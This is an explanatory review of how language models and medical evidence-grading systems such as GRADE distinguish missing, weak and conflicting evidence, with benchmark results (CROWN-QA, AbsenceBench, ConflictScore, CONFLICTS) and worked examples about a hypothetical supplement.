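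The drug labels and the title lists of computational linguistics conferences supplied 1,599 items in sets of three. The larger, synthetic part of CROWN-QA consists of 2,500 matched pairs on subjects such as student records, grant rules and medical contraindications. Both items in a pair have the same question and listed facts, and differ only in how they describe the source. In one pair, a model sees three paper titles from an invented conference and must decide whether the conference published a paper on "structured prompt plans". The titles come from either "the master index", which would justify a "no", or "the highlights digest", which would not.

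This design defeats a model with a fixed habit. A model that always answers "unknown" makes no over-closure errors, and one that always answers "no" makes no under-closure errors, but neither gets a single pair right. Coin-flipping would get 25% of pairs right. Min and colleagues tested three models, first with a plain prompt that did not explain the rule:

| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure | Both items in a pair right |
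|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |

All three models leaned towards "no", and Gemma did so almost regardless of the evidence. The prompt may explain some of this, because it used the label "certified negative" without defining it. When Min and colleagues stated the rule, over-closure fell to 26.9% for Qwen, 13.3% for Haiku and 44.6% for Gemma.

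### Partial lists that carry no warning

In half of the pairs, the item whose correct answer is "unknown" shows a partial list. In the other half, it shows a list that is complete but covers the wrong scope, such as only the main track of a conference when the question is about every track. With the plain prompt, the models answered "no" to both items far more often when the list was partial. Qwen did so in 57% of partial-list pairs and 15% of wrong-scope pairs, Haiku in 68% and 13%, and Gemma in 98% and 54%.

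The wording mattered even more. Some items described coverage outright ("this is the complete list"), while others conveyed it only through the type of source. A "master index" or "canonical register" was complete, and an "activity feed", "update bulletin", "highlights digest" or "briefing summary" was partial. When the prompt stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, all three models handled explicit descriptions well but failed on the implicit ones:

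| Model | Partial-list pairs right, coverage stated outright | Partial-list pairs right, coverage implied by source type |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99.4% | 6.4% |

Nearly all the failures in the last column were over-closure. The models correctly answered "no" for at least nine in ten of the complete sources, but they also gave that answer for most of the digests and feeds.

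This weakness matters for retrieval because a system that cuts documents into short passages nearly always gives its model partial evidence, and the passages are rarely labeled as partial. An assistant given two paragraphs from a page on X's interactions is in much the same position as a model given the highlights digest.

Min and colleagues also had the models write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered, and whether the evidence was complete for the question. In wrong answers, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence (50% of the time for Qwen, 45% for Haiku and 72% for Gemma). This result and the high scores for explicit wording suggest that it could help to record coverage when a document is fetched ("paragraphs 3 and 4 of 40") instead of leaving the model to infer it. Min and colleagues did not test this on retrieved passages.

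### Why asking for caution trades one error for another

An obvious fix is to tell the model to answer "unknown" whenever it has doubts about coverage. Min and colleagues added such an instruction to the prompt that stated the rule:

| Model | Over-closure, before and after | Under-closure, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.9% → 13.0% | 13.2% → 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.3% → 12.1% | 19.6% → 21.7% |
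| Gemma-4-12B | 44.6% → 31.0% | 5.4% → 6.8% |

For Qwen, the instruction removed about 350 wrong "no" answers but created about 435 wrong "unknown" answers. With the instruction, Qwen answered "unknown" at lower levels of doubt but was no better at telling a register from a digest. When only the type of source indicated whether a list was complete, Qwen's accuracy rose by 16 percentage points on partial lists and fell by 18 on complete ones.

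The trade-off was worse for some models than for others. Haiku barely changed. Gemma gained more than it lost because it became more careful with lists whose wording made it fairly clear that they were partial, but it still answered "no" every time when a list was only implicitly partial. An instruction to act on doubt has no effect on a model that treats a digest as certainly complete. Asking the models to review their first answer was no more reliable. It cut Qwen's over-closure to 8.8% but raised its under-closure to 42.3%.

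### Real documents, and the limits of the test

On real documents, which error was more common depended on the model. With the plain prompt, Qwen was too cautious about drug labels. It answered "unknown" for every incomplete version, but also for about three-quarters of the complete sections. Haiku and Gemma usually recognised the complete sections but often answered "no" from a single subsection.

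With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, all three models were right on all of the single-subsection drug-label items, at least 94% of the complete sections and at least 85% of the Highlights items. But partial lists of conference titles with no warning remained difficult. With the same prompt, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" for 66.5% of them, Haiku for 27.8% and Gemma for 3.4%.

These figures come from three small models, and larger ones may do better. Min and colleagues built the synthetic items, chose which source types counted as partial, and checked only a sample by hand. They report no test of how people read a phrase like "activity feed", so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores. The researchers also selected the extracts from real documents, and the questions about them concern exact phrases, which people seldom ask about.

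The two permitted answers are also less precise than the Bayesian formula. In one example from *When Absence Is Evidence*, the question is whether any paper at a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The evidence is the top 20 results of a keyword search, none of which has the phrase, and the right answer under the rule is "unknown". But if the search was for that phrase, a matching title would probably have appeared near the top, so its absence makes such a paper unlikely. An assistant free to choose its own words could say that a search for the phrase found no such title and that it hasn't seen the full list.

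### Gaps that are marked, and gaps that are not

A model has to notice a gap before it can judge what the gap means. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a score that penalises both missed lines and wrongly listed ones, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6.

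Added lines were much easier to find than deleted ones. Three of the models scored about 99.5 when Fu and colleagues inserted sentences from Harry Potter into the poems, but 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 when they deleted lines. They suggest this is because a language model works by attending to pieces of text, and a deleted line leaves no text to attend to. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when they put a visible marker in place of each deleted line, which supports this explanation. The models date from early 2025, so these scores are not a guide to current systems.

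Marking a value as missing doesn't guarantee that a model will treat the gap correctly. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave two models small tables of candidates in which one field read "NOT_SUPPLIED". Bronder explained in the prompt that this meant "unknown, not false", and let the models look up the missing value with one tool call. In one case, a candidate needed three "yes" entries to qualify. Lucas had all three, while Emma had two and a missing field. The task was to name the only qualifying candidate, or to answer "not established" if there wasn't exactly one. Qwen3-32B, one of the two models, noted that a "yes" for Emma would mean that two people qualified. It then excluded her because nothing confirmed her entry, and named Lucas without looking up the value.

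Qwen gave an unsupported answer of this kind in 33 of 512 responses, or about 6%. The other model, a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, looked up the missing value all 512 times. Most of the prompts that led Qwen to give such an answer did so in only one of two attempts, so the failure was partly due to chance. The explanation that Qwen was reading "unknown" as "no" is an interpretation based on individual examples of its written reasoning.

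Bronder then returned to the exact point at which each of the 33 answers had occurred and continued the conversation in three ways:

| Reply from the tool | Result in the 33 cases |
|---|---|
| A value that undermined the answer | Qwen withdrew all 33 answers |
| A value that supported the answer | Qwen kept all 33 answers |
| A reply in the same format, with no value | Qwen kept all 33 answers |

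The replies differed by a single character, and an extra turn without new information changed nothing, so the retractions were a response to the missing fact.

Bronder also tested an automatic check. A program tries every possible value of the missing field. If the right answer depends on that value and the model has already committed to an answer, the program fetches the value and gives it to the model. This happened in 21 of 64 cases. Ten of those 21 answers were wrong, and eleven were right by luck. With the missing values, Qwen corrected all ten and kept the other eleven, which now had support. The check doesn't require the right answer in advance, but it does require a table with a marked gap and a fixed rule for choosing the winner, both of which are absent from the pages that an assistant finds about X and blood thinners.

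## How medicine grades missing, weak and inconsistent evidence

An assistant given packet B has to decide how far to trust five trials that disagree. Medical reviewers face the same problem when they combine studies, and many use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An informal group of researchers began developing it in 2000, partly because health organisations were grading evidence in incompatible ways. More than 120 organisations now use or endorse it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, and Cochrane expects it in all its reviews. In 2025 the medical journal BMJ published Core GRADE, a series of seven articles that condenses two decades of guidance.

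### How reviewers reach a grade

Reviewers grade the evidence on one outcome at a time, so a treatment can have several grades. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, gives the example of probiotics for children on antibiotics. The evidence that probiotics prevent diarrhoea in children under five is of moderate certainty, but the evidence on side effects is of low certainty, partly because only 11 of the 16 trials reported them. Supplement X would need separate grades for cramps, sleep and bleeding.

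The process has five steps:

1. Reviewers define the people, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. For X, this might be adults with night cramps, X, a placebo, and weekly cramps after three months.
2. They set a starting level. Randomised trials start at "high". Other studies start at "low", because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't.
3. They lower the level for any of five problems: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. A serious problem costs one level and a very serious one usually costs two. The levels below "high" are "moderate", "low" and "very low".
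4. They may raise the level, mostly for studies without randomisation.
5. They record the final level and the reason for each change.

There are three reasons to raise a grade. One is a large effect, such as the roughly 70% lower odds of head injury among cyclists who wore helmets. Another is an effect that grows with the dose. In studies of the painkiller rofecoxib, the risk of heart and circulatory problems was 1.33 times as high at doses below 25 milligrams a day and 2.19 times as high above that. The third is that the likely biases would make the effect look smaller. For example, researchers found higher death rates in for-profit hospitals, even though the non-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients.

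Schünemann and colleagues define certainty as confidence that an estimated effect is close to the true one. The GRADE Working Group now describes it as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. The newer definition makes it easier to grade null results, because reviewers can have high certainty that an effect is too small to matter.

### What the five problems mean

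Of the five reasons for lowering a grade, only one is a conflict between sources, while three concern evidence that is missing in some way.

| Reason for lowering | The problem | Relation to silence and conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies | Neither: the evidence exists but may be wrong |
| Inconsistency | Results differ and nobody can explain why | Conflict |
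| Indirectness | The studies cover different people, doses, comparisons or outcomes | Partly missing: nobody studied quite this question |
| Imprecision | Too few people or events | Partly missing: there is too little data |
| Publication bias | Researchers probably left some results unpublished | Missing in a way that favours one answer |

*Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) defines inconsistency as unexplained variability in results. If trials enrol very different patients and their results still agree, they are not inconsistent, and the finding applies more widely. When the results differ, reviewers check how far apart the estimates are, whether they fall on opposite sides of a chosen threshold, and whether their confidence intervals overlap.

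Whether trials conflict can depend on the threshold reviewers use. In 12 of 13 trials of a local painkiller after knee replacement, the estimate favoured the treatment, so the trials largely agree that it relieves pain. But if patients only notice a reduction of at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, eight trials reach that threshold and five fall short. Reviewers who ask whether the relief is large enough to matter would therefore lower the grade for inconsistency.

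When results appear to conflict, reviewers using GRADE look for an explanation before lowering their certainty rating. They should choose a few possible explanations before seeing the results and predict the direction of each difference. If an explanation is credible, they grade the evidence for each group of patients separately. For instance, a single average for surgery on a narrowed neck artery would be misleading for both groups, because the surgery helps patients with symptoms and severe narrowing but appears to harm those with no symptoms and mild narrowing.

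Convincing explanations are uncommon. In trials of beta blockers for heart failure, deaths fell by a further 18% for every five beats per minute that the drug slowed the heart. This result was unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.006), but the researchers had tested 12 hypotheses and had compared trials with one another instead of comparing doses within a trial. Guyatt and colleagues rate the heart-rate explanation as only moderately credible.

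Evidence is indirect when it comes from people who differ from the person being advised, as when the magnesium trials in older adults are used to advise a pregnant woman. Imprecision, like inconsistency, depends on the threshold. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which steroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If the smallest benefit that matters is 5 fewer deaths per 1,000, the whole interval is above it. If it is 10, the interval includes benefits too small to matter, and reviewers lower the grade.

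Studies can be missing from the literature because of their results, a problem called publication bias. Fourteen studies of plant compounds called flavonoids for haemorrhoids showed large benefits, but they included only 1,432 patients in total, and many had industry sponsors. Schünemann and colleagues say this raises the question of whether unfavourable studies went unpublished. The 14 published studies could agree perfectly because the conflicting ones are missing.

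### A non-significant result can mean very little

Altman and Bland objected in 1995 to calling trials "negative" when they find no statistically significant difference, because many such trials are too small to detect one. Of 71 such trials from 1978–79 in a check they cited, only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Trials from 1988 were no better.

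The undersized trial of treatments for bleeding veins had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference its investigators cared about was real. It had the same chance if there was no difference, because 5% is the usual rate of false alarms. This makes m and f equal in the previous section's formula for silence, so a non-significant result leaves the odds of a real difference unchanged. If the trial had had a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the same result would have cut those odds to about a tenth of their previous value.

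The opposite error is to treat a non-significant difference as real. *Beyond statistical significance*, a study of 2,337 Cochrane reviews, found 139 cases in which reviewers emphasised a meaningful difference in a non-significant result. In about a quarter of these, they stated that one treatment was more beneficial or harmful without mentioning the statistical uncertainty.

### Four results for supplement X

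Suppose that without X, 400 in 1,000 people with cramps would still have them every week after three months, and that the smallest difference that matters is 50 per 1,000. A risk ratio is the risk with X divided by the risk without it, so 0.90 means a 10% lower risk of weekly cramps. The trials are randomised and have no problems beyond those shown.

| Result | Difference per 1,000 people | Grade | A reviewer's conclusion |
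|---|---|---|---|
| Precise null: risk ratio 1.00, interval 0.95 to 1.05 | 0 (20 fewer to 20 more) | High | X makes little or no difference |
| Imprecise null: risk ratio 0.90, interval 0.50 to 1.62 | 40 fewer (200 fewer to 248 more) | Low | The data fit a large benefit, a large harm or neither |
| Opposed trials: two near 0.45, two near 1.2 | 104 fewer on average | Moderate or lower | The trials disagree, and the average doesn't describe any of them |
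| No trials | No estimate | None | Nobody knows from trials whether X helps |

Both null results are "not significant", so a summary with only that phrase would make them look alike, even though they reflect different amounts of data. At these risks, a single trial would need about 9,200 people to produce the precise interval, but only about 70 to produce the imprecise one.

Reviewers would usually lower the grade for the imprecise null by two levels, because the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. The summary also depends on the threshold for an important benefit. The estimate of 40 fewer is below the threshold of 50, so reviewers rate their certainty that X makes little or no difference. If the threshold were 30, they would instead rate their certainty that X has an important benefit. The certainty is low in both cases, but the standard wording would change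 from "may have little to no benefit" to "may have an important benefit". An assistant that repeats only that wording would mislead the person about what the trial found, and giving the interval would be more useful.

*Core GRADE 3* gives an invented example of trials with opposing results. Two trials found that the treatment cut the risk by more than half, while two found increases of 17% and 25%. The pooled risk ratio is 0.74, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.86, which looks like solid evidence of benefit. Reviewers who used that interval would lower the grade only for inconsistency, to "moderate".

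That interval comes from a fixed-effect calculation, which assumes that every trial measures the same true effect. A random-effects calculation allows the true effect to vary between trials. For these four trials, a common version gives an average of 0.73 and an interval from about 0.41 to 1.30, which includes both important benefit and important harm. If reviewers also lowered the grade for imprecision, they would reach "very low", although this second penalty would come mostly from the same disagreement between trials. The random-effects calculation makes conflicting evidence look like a lack of evidence, as Yager's rule does.

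Suppose again that the favourable trials gave a much higher dose of X. Chance would be a poor explanation for such different results, but dose might not be the right one. With only four trials, any other difference between the two pairs, such as the patients' age, would explain the results equally well. A trial that randomly assigned people to the higher or lower dose would be much better evidence.

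Even the lowest grade, "very low", describes studies that exist, so if there are no trials, there is nothing to grade. Schünemann and colleagues tell reviewers to list every important outcome they planned to study, whether or not they found data on it. Readers can then see that nobody measured cramps, for example, without having to notice that cramps are missing from the table.

A row without an estimate may still contain evidence. In an example about compression stockings for long flights, the effect on blood clots in the lungs was "not estimable" because none of the 2,821 participants had one, which is evidence that such clots are rare on these flights. By a common rule of thumb, no cases among 2,821 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,000. Only four of the nine studies supplied data on side effects, so the reader can't assume that there were none in the other five.

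### Where medicine merges the cases

A grade on its own doesn't distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. These two invented bodies of evidence both start at "high" and end at "very low":

| Evidence | Levels lost | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| One trial of X in 30 runners, used to advise pregnant women | Indirectness 1, imprecision 2 | Very low |
| Six trials of X in pregnant women with opposite results, serious flaws and signs of unpublished studies | Inconsistency 1, risk of bias 1, publication bias 1 | Very low |

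In the runners' case, there is almost no evidence about pregnant women, so a decent trial would help. In the other case, a seventh trial with the same flaws would add little. Someone would need to work out why the six disagree and find the missing results.

Conflict between trials can also be hard to see from a fairly good grade. *Core GRADE 3* advises that reviewers will rarely have a compelling reason to lower a grade by two levels for inconsistency. Evidence from large, well-run trials that disagree sharply could therefore get a "moderate" grade, the same as evidence from trials that agree but give a slightly wide confidence interval.

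GRADE preserves the distinction between missing and conflicting evidence in the reasons given for each grade. Cochrane requires reviewers to justify every grade, and a typical footnote reads "due to imprecision and inconsistency". An assistant that retrieves the grade without the footnote loses this distinction. Cochrane also requires reviewers to consider variation between results when interpreting them, particularly when the effects point in different directions.

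The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on screening and other preventive care, groups missing, weak and inconsistent evidence together. It grades its recommendations from A to D, but issues an "I statement" when the evidence is insufficient to weigh benefits against harms because it is "lacking, of poor quality, or conflicting".

In 2021, for example, the Task Force issued an I statement on screening adults without symptoms for vitamin D deficiency. It found no studies that directly tested the benefits of screening, but it did find adequate evidence that treating the deficiency in people without symptoms doesn't reduce deaths or fractures. The I statement therefore covered both a lack of studies and some informative null results. The full statement explains this, but someone told only that the evidence is "insufficient" wouldn't learn about the null results.

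The single label is reasonable for the Task Force's purpose, because a doctor deciding whether to offer a test needs to know that the panel can't recommend for or against it, whatever the reason. An adviser deciding whether to search further or compare the existing studies also needs to know the reason.

### Reviews that find no studies

Some reviews find no study that meets their criteria, even after a thorough search, and are called empty. The University of Birmingham's *How empty are empty reviews?* reports that nearly 9% of Cochrane reviews were empty in August 2010. It warns that readers may ignore an empty review, be confused by it, or take it as evidence that the treatment doesn't work.

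If reviewers search the main databases and trial registers well and find nothing, that is good evidence that no eligible trial existed on the search date. It isn't evidence about the treatment's effect, because if no trials have been run, the search will find none whether or not the treatment works. A review that accepts only randomised trials can also be empty even though hundreds of patients have taken the treatment in less rigorous studies.

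According to the Birmingham study, some reviewers then offer no conclusion, some rely on published studies whose quality nobody has assessed, and some draw conclusions without evidence. Lasserson's *CEU screening programme* lists a related error that Cochrane's editors have seen: giving too much prominence to ineligible studies or extending positive results from other reviews.

Those studies may still be useful, for example to show that a treatment is impractical or might cause harm. Cochrane EPOC's *Reporting empty reviews and results from excluded studies* (2017) suggests that reviewers who want to use weaker studies for such secondary questions should specify what the studies must include, such as a clear description of the treatment in a case study. An assistant could similarly say that it found no trials of X for cramps, then describe any case reports separately.

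### Certainty and strength of advice are separate

GRADE separates certainty about an effect from the strength of a recommendation. A recommendation is either strong or conditional, and either for or against. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that the strength of a recommendation depends on certainty, the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, and what patients value. For example, there may be high-certainty evidence that a cancer drug prolongs life and causes serious harm. The recommendation may still be conditional because reasonable patients would make different choices.

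Strong recommendations normally require high or moderate certainty, but there are exceptions. In GRADE guidance from 2013, Andrews and colleagues described five situations in which weak evidence can support one:

| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The condition threatens life and the treatment may help | Bleeding in the brain while taking the blood thinner warfarin | Give vitamin K or plasma to restore clotting |
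| The benefit is uncertain but the harm or cost is certain | Whole-body scans to look for cancer | Don't scan |
| Two options may work equally well and one is clearly safer | An early stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria | Treat the infection before trying radiotherapy or surgery |
| Two options certainly work equally well and one may be riskier | High blood pressure in pregnancy | Avoid ACE inhibitors, which may cause harm |
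| The benefit is modest and the possible harm is catastrophic | Testosterone for men with or at risk of prostate cancer | Don't give it |

The last situation matters for the person who takes a blood thinner. Suppose good trials showed that X prevents an occasional cramp, and a few case reports linked it to severe bleeding in people on that drug. The evidence of harm would have low or very low certainty, but a doctor could still firmly advise against X because a major bleed is far worse than an occasional cramp. An assistant that softened its advice to match the certainty of the evidence would give the wrong impression of how important it is to avoid X.

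Guideline panels have often gone beyond these exceptions or stretched them. Alexander and colleagues (2014) examined 456 recommendations that the World Health Organization made using GRADE between 2007 and 2012. Of the 289 strong recommendations, 160 (55%) rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of these may fit the five situations, but such a large share suggests panels were not treating strong recommendations based on weak evidence as rare exceptions. A strong recommendation is therefore not a reliable sign of strong evidence.

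### Criticisms and replies

Two reviewers may give the same evidence different grades. In a 2005 pilot study by Atkins and colleagues, 17 people graded the evidence for 12 questions. Their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.82 across the questions, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They easily settled most of their disagreements through discussion.

Mustafa and colleagues (2013) later had 25 people grade the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Ten were students of research methods and fifteen were members of the GRADE Working Group. The reliability of a single rater's judgement rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. This is good evidence that the procedure makes trained people more consistent, but their grades could still be wrong, since people who follow the same rules can make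 the same mistake. Because raters still disagreed, some labels in an AI training or test set built from these grades would depend on who assigned them.

GRADE's defenders don't treat the need for judgement as a flaw. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of questions and answers, says that ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people who make them. Cochrane's safeguard is to have raters, ideally two working independently, agree on any downgrade and publish their reasons. Readers who disagree can then see which step they would change. This works well for a published table, but less well once someone has copied the grade without the reasons.

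The choice of threshold raises a similar concern. The knee replacement trials lose a level for inconsistency under one threshold but not the other. The two thresholds apply to different questions, whether the painkiller works at all and whether it works well enough for patients to notice, so the grades can differ without being arbitrary. They are misleading only if reviewers don't state which question they answered.

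A letter to the BMJ responding to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) argued that reviewers often misapply GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. The rules require reviewers to lower the grade for flaws, but reviewers have to find the flaws first, and a formal label can make a careless assessment look rigorous. The GRADE Working Group asks people to say they used GRADE only if they considered every reason for lowering or raising a grade, and it discourages modified versions.

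Guyatt and other GRADE developers acknowledge that two decades of separate papers had left the guidance poorly organised and partly out of date, and they wrote the Core GRADE series to fix this. Older reviews may therefore follow different rules from current ones, particularly on thresholds, so an assistant that compares two grades should check when and how reviewers assigned them.

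## How a system detects which state its sources are in

Reviewers using GRADE read every trial before they decide whether the evidence is thin or inconsistent. An AI system has to make a similar judgement in seconds about the pages a search returned. Most detection methods compare texts, using a language model to check an answer's claims against the documents. A newer approach examines the numbers inside the model as it processes the documents, before it writes anything.

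### Labels for claims

A system can check an answer against source documents by splitting it into short factual claims, labeling each claim by whether the documents support it, and combining the labels. It can detect only the states that its labels distinguish. FEVER, a dataset of about 185,000 claims that James Thorne and colleagues published in 2018, has three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. These separate missing evidence from contradicting evidence, but none fits a claim that some evidence supports and other evidence refutes.

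Michael Schlichtkrull and colleagues built AVeriTeC in 2023 from claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. It adds a fourth label, for conflicting evidence, which also covers cherry-picking, where a claim is technically true but leaves out important context. The label therefore doesn't always mean that sources disagree.

Some later systems merge the labels again. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) checks whether AI-written text stays faithful to its source material. Its verdict "Not Fully Supported" covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it never addresses, while "Inconclusive" covers ambiguous and conflicting sources. These verdicts are enough for an editor who wants to remove unsupported sentences. But the claim "X relieves night cramps" would get the same verdict for packet A, where no page mentions cramps, and for packet C, where a large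 trial found no relief.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, show how much information can be lost when refuted and unsettled claims share one label. They had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked claims from them against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims on subjects it covers, refuted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. A checker with only two labels would report about 32% as "not supported", which a reader could easily mistake for an error rate.

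A smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, assigned those labels, and it chose "refuted" too often. Saeed and Razniewski had a human annotator review 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind. The annotator judged only 24 claims to be refuted and 38 to be unsettled by the evidence, so at least nine of the 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong.

A checker therefore needs an explicit rule that "not mentioned" does not mean "refuted", so that a page about X's price can't count against the claim that X relieves cramps. The exception is when a source covers the whole question, as a complete interaction list does. An omission from that source can then count as a refutation, but the checker can apply this exception only if someone has recorded what the source covers.

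### Why each document needs its own label

A checker with the right labels can still miss a conflict if it treats all the documents as one source. FActScore, a checker from 2023, accepts a claim if any document supports it. Given packet B, it would accept both "X relieves night cramps", which three trials support, and "X does not relieve night cramps", which the other two support.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead check each claim against each document:

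1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. For every pair of a claim and a document, the model chooses "supports", "contradicts" or "irrelevant". A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it.
3. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

Two scores summarise the labels:

- ConflictScore-Count (CS-C) = claims in conflict / all claims
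- ConflictScore-Ratio (CS-R) = the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better, because the scores penalise answers that present one side of a dispute as fact. Suppose an assistant with packet B answers "X relieves night cramps, and researchers have tested it in trials." Three trials support the first claim and two contradict it, so that claim is in conflict and its ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. All five trials support the second claim, so its ratio is 0. CS-C is 1/2, or 0.5, and CS-R is (0.4 + 0)/2, or 0.2.

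A better answer would be "X relieved night cramps in some trials but not in others." If the model treats this as one claim, every trial supports part of it and both scores are 0. If the model splits it into two claims, it may label the unfavourable trials as contradicting the first and the favourable trials as contradicting the second. CS-C then rises to 1 and CS-R to 0.5, although the sentence is the same.

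Liu and colleagues suspect that this affected their own tests, in which three models wrote reports from conflicting web pages. Detailed instructions to hedge and to attribute each statement to its source raised the CS-C of one of them, Qwen3-32B, from 0.54 to 0.56.

The scores are also a poor guide to silence. This table applies them to an answer that consists only of the claim "X relieves night cramps":

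| Documents | Support | Contradict | Irrelevant | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet A: silent pages | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |
| Packet B: split trials | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Packet C: precise trial, no relief | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Five favourable trials | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CS-C is 0 in three of the four rows, including the one where the only trial refutes the claim. The counts of supporting, contradicting and irrelevant documents differ in every row, so a system that needs to detect the evidence state should keep those counts.

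Even the counts weight all documents equally, regardless of a trial's size or a website's reliability. This can mislead a model that receives the conflict labels as feedback. When Liu and colleagues told four models which conflicts they had found and asked them to answer multiple-choice questions again, accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points over plain retrieval. But one model that had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum switched to the wrong answer because several official-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal too.

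### How accurately the labels reveal conflict

To test the labelling step, Liu and colleagues assembled 2,293 items from five existing datasets, each pairing a claim with a set of documents. Some documents were real web pages about contested questions. Others described different people or places with the same name, or were passages in which a person or a model had changed a fact. Three models then judged whether the documents in each item conflicted over the claim. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 93.5% of the items, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 93.1% and GPT-5.4 mini on 92.8%. Gemini found 90% of the conflicts and correctly reported no conflict in 98% of the other items.

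These figures partly reflect how easy the items without conflict were. In four of the five datasets, each of these items had one supporting passage and two random passages from other questions. A random passage is easier to recognise as irrelevant than a page about X's effect on sleep. In the dataset of contested questions, where every page was on topic, accuracy on items without conflict fell to 84% for Gemini and 71% for Haiku, though there were only 79 such items. The test didn't treat complete silence as a separate outcome, so the results don't show whether the method would recognise packet A.

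Liu and colleagues examined 50 of Gemini's roughly 150 errors:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated label in the original dataset | 28 |
| A document that contradicts itself | 11 |
| Faulty inference by the model | 6 |
| Confusion between people or things with similar names | 5 |

One page about whether cats understand human emotions describes research suggesting that they can, then concludes that there is no evidence. The dataset's label was "supports" and Gemini chose "contradicts", but no single label fits both parts of the page. The 28 labelling faults suggest that Gemini's true accuracy was higher than 93.5%. However, the researchers checked only the cases where Gemini disagreed with the dataset, so they would have missed any where both gave the same wrong label.

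In at least one of the 28 cases, Gemini seems to have labeled absent evidence as a contradiction. The claim was that surfing would become an Olympic sport, and the relevant passage listed sports that had applied in 2008, which didn't include surfing. The dataset's label, "supports", was clearly wrong, but Gemini's label, "contradicts", isn't right either. "Irrelevant" would have been better, because a list of applicants from 2008 doesn't cover later years.

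The labelling prompt encourages this mistake. It sensibly defines an "irrelevant" document as one with no information that could support or contradict the claim. But its worked example pairs the claim that Chopin was a famous musician with a document that lists him among Polish scientists, and labels the pair "contradicts", even though someone can be both. By the example's reasoning, a page that describes X as a sleep aid would contradict the claim that X relieves cramps. A stricter prompt would allow "contradicts" only when the claim and the document can't both be true.

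### Why the sources disagree

For packet B, the labels for the claim "X relieves night cramps" conflict. But if the two unfavourable trials used a much lower dose, they are irrelevant to the claim "a high dose of X relieves night cramps", and the conflict disappears. So after a system detects a disagreement, it still needs to identify what kind it is.

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, distinguish five cases and specify the answer that each calls for. Their benchmark, CONFLICTS, contains 458 questions with about nine web pages each, nearly all from Google searches:

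| Type | Questions | Example | Answer it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | A direct answer, with no added doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | The partial answers combined, not presented as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | A neutral account of the disagreement |
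| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | The most recent answer |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | An answer from reliable sources that ignores the false one |

Complementary information and outdated information both look like conflicts between sources. Annotators identified complementary information by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources. Search snippets were often not enough to decide this. For "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full pages showed that these dates referred to different events in the company's history.

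The categories suit general questions better than medical ones. Contradictory research findings share a category with matters of opinion, such as whether humans are fundamentally good or evil. A neutral summary of both sides is reasonable for a question about human nature, but not for packet B if one side has much better evidence. The benchmark also has no category for absent evidence, because Cattan and colleagues removed the 18 questions for which the search found nothing relevant.

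Models struggled to identify the type. The best of those tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the expert annotators on 65.3% of the questions. The right kind of answer depends on the type. With an ordinary prompt, the models gave the right kind for 59% to 68% of the questions, as rated by a judging model that had agreed with people in 89 of 100 cases. Supplying the correct type raised this share by about 24 percentage points on average, while having each model use its own predicted type raised it by about 9 points.

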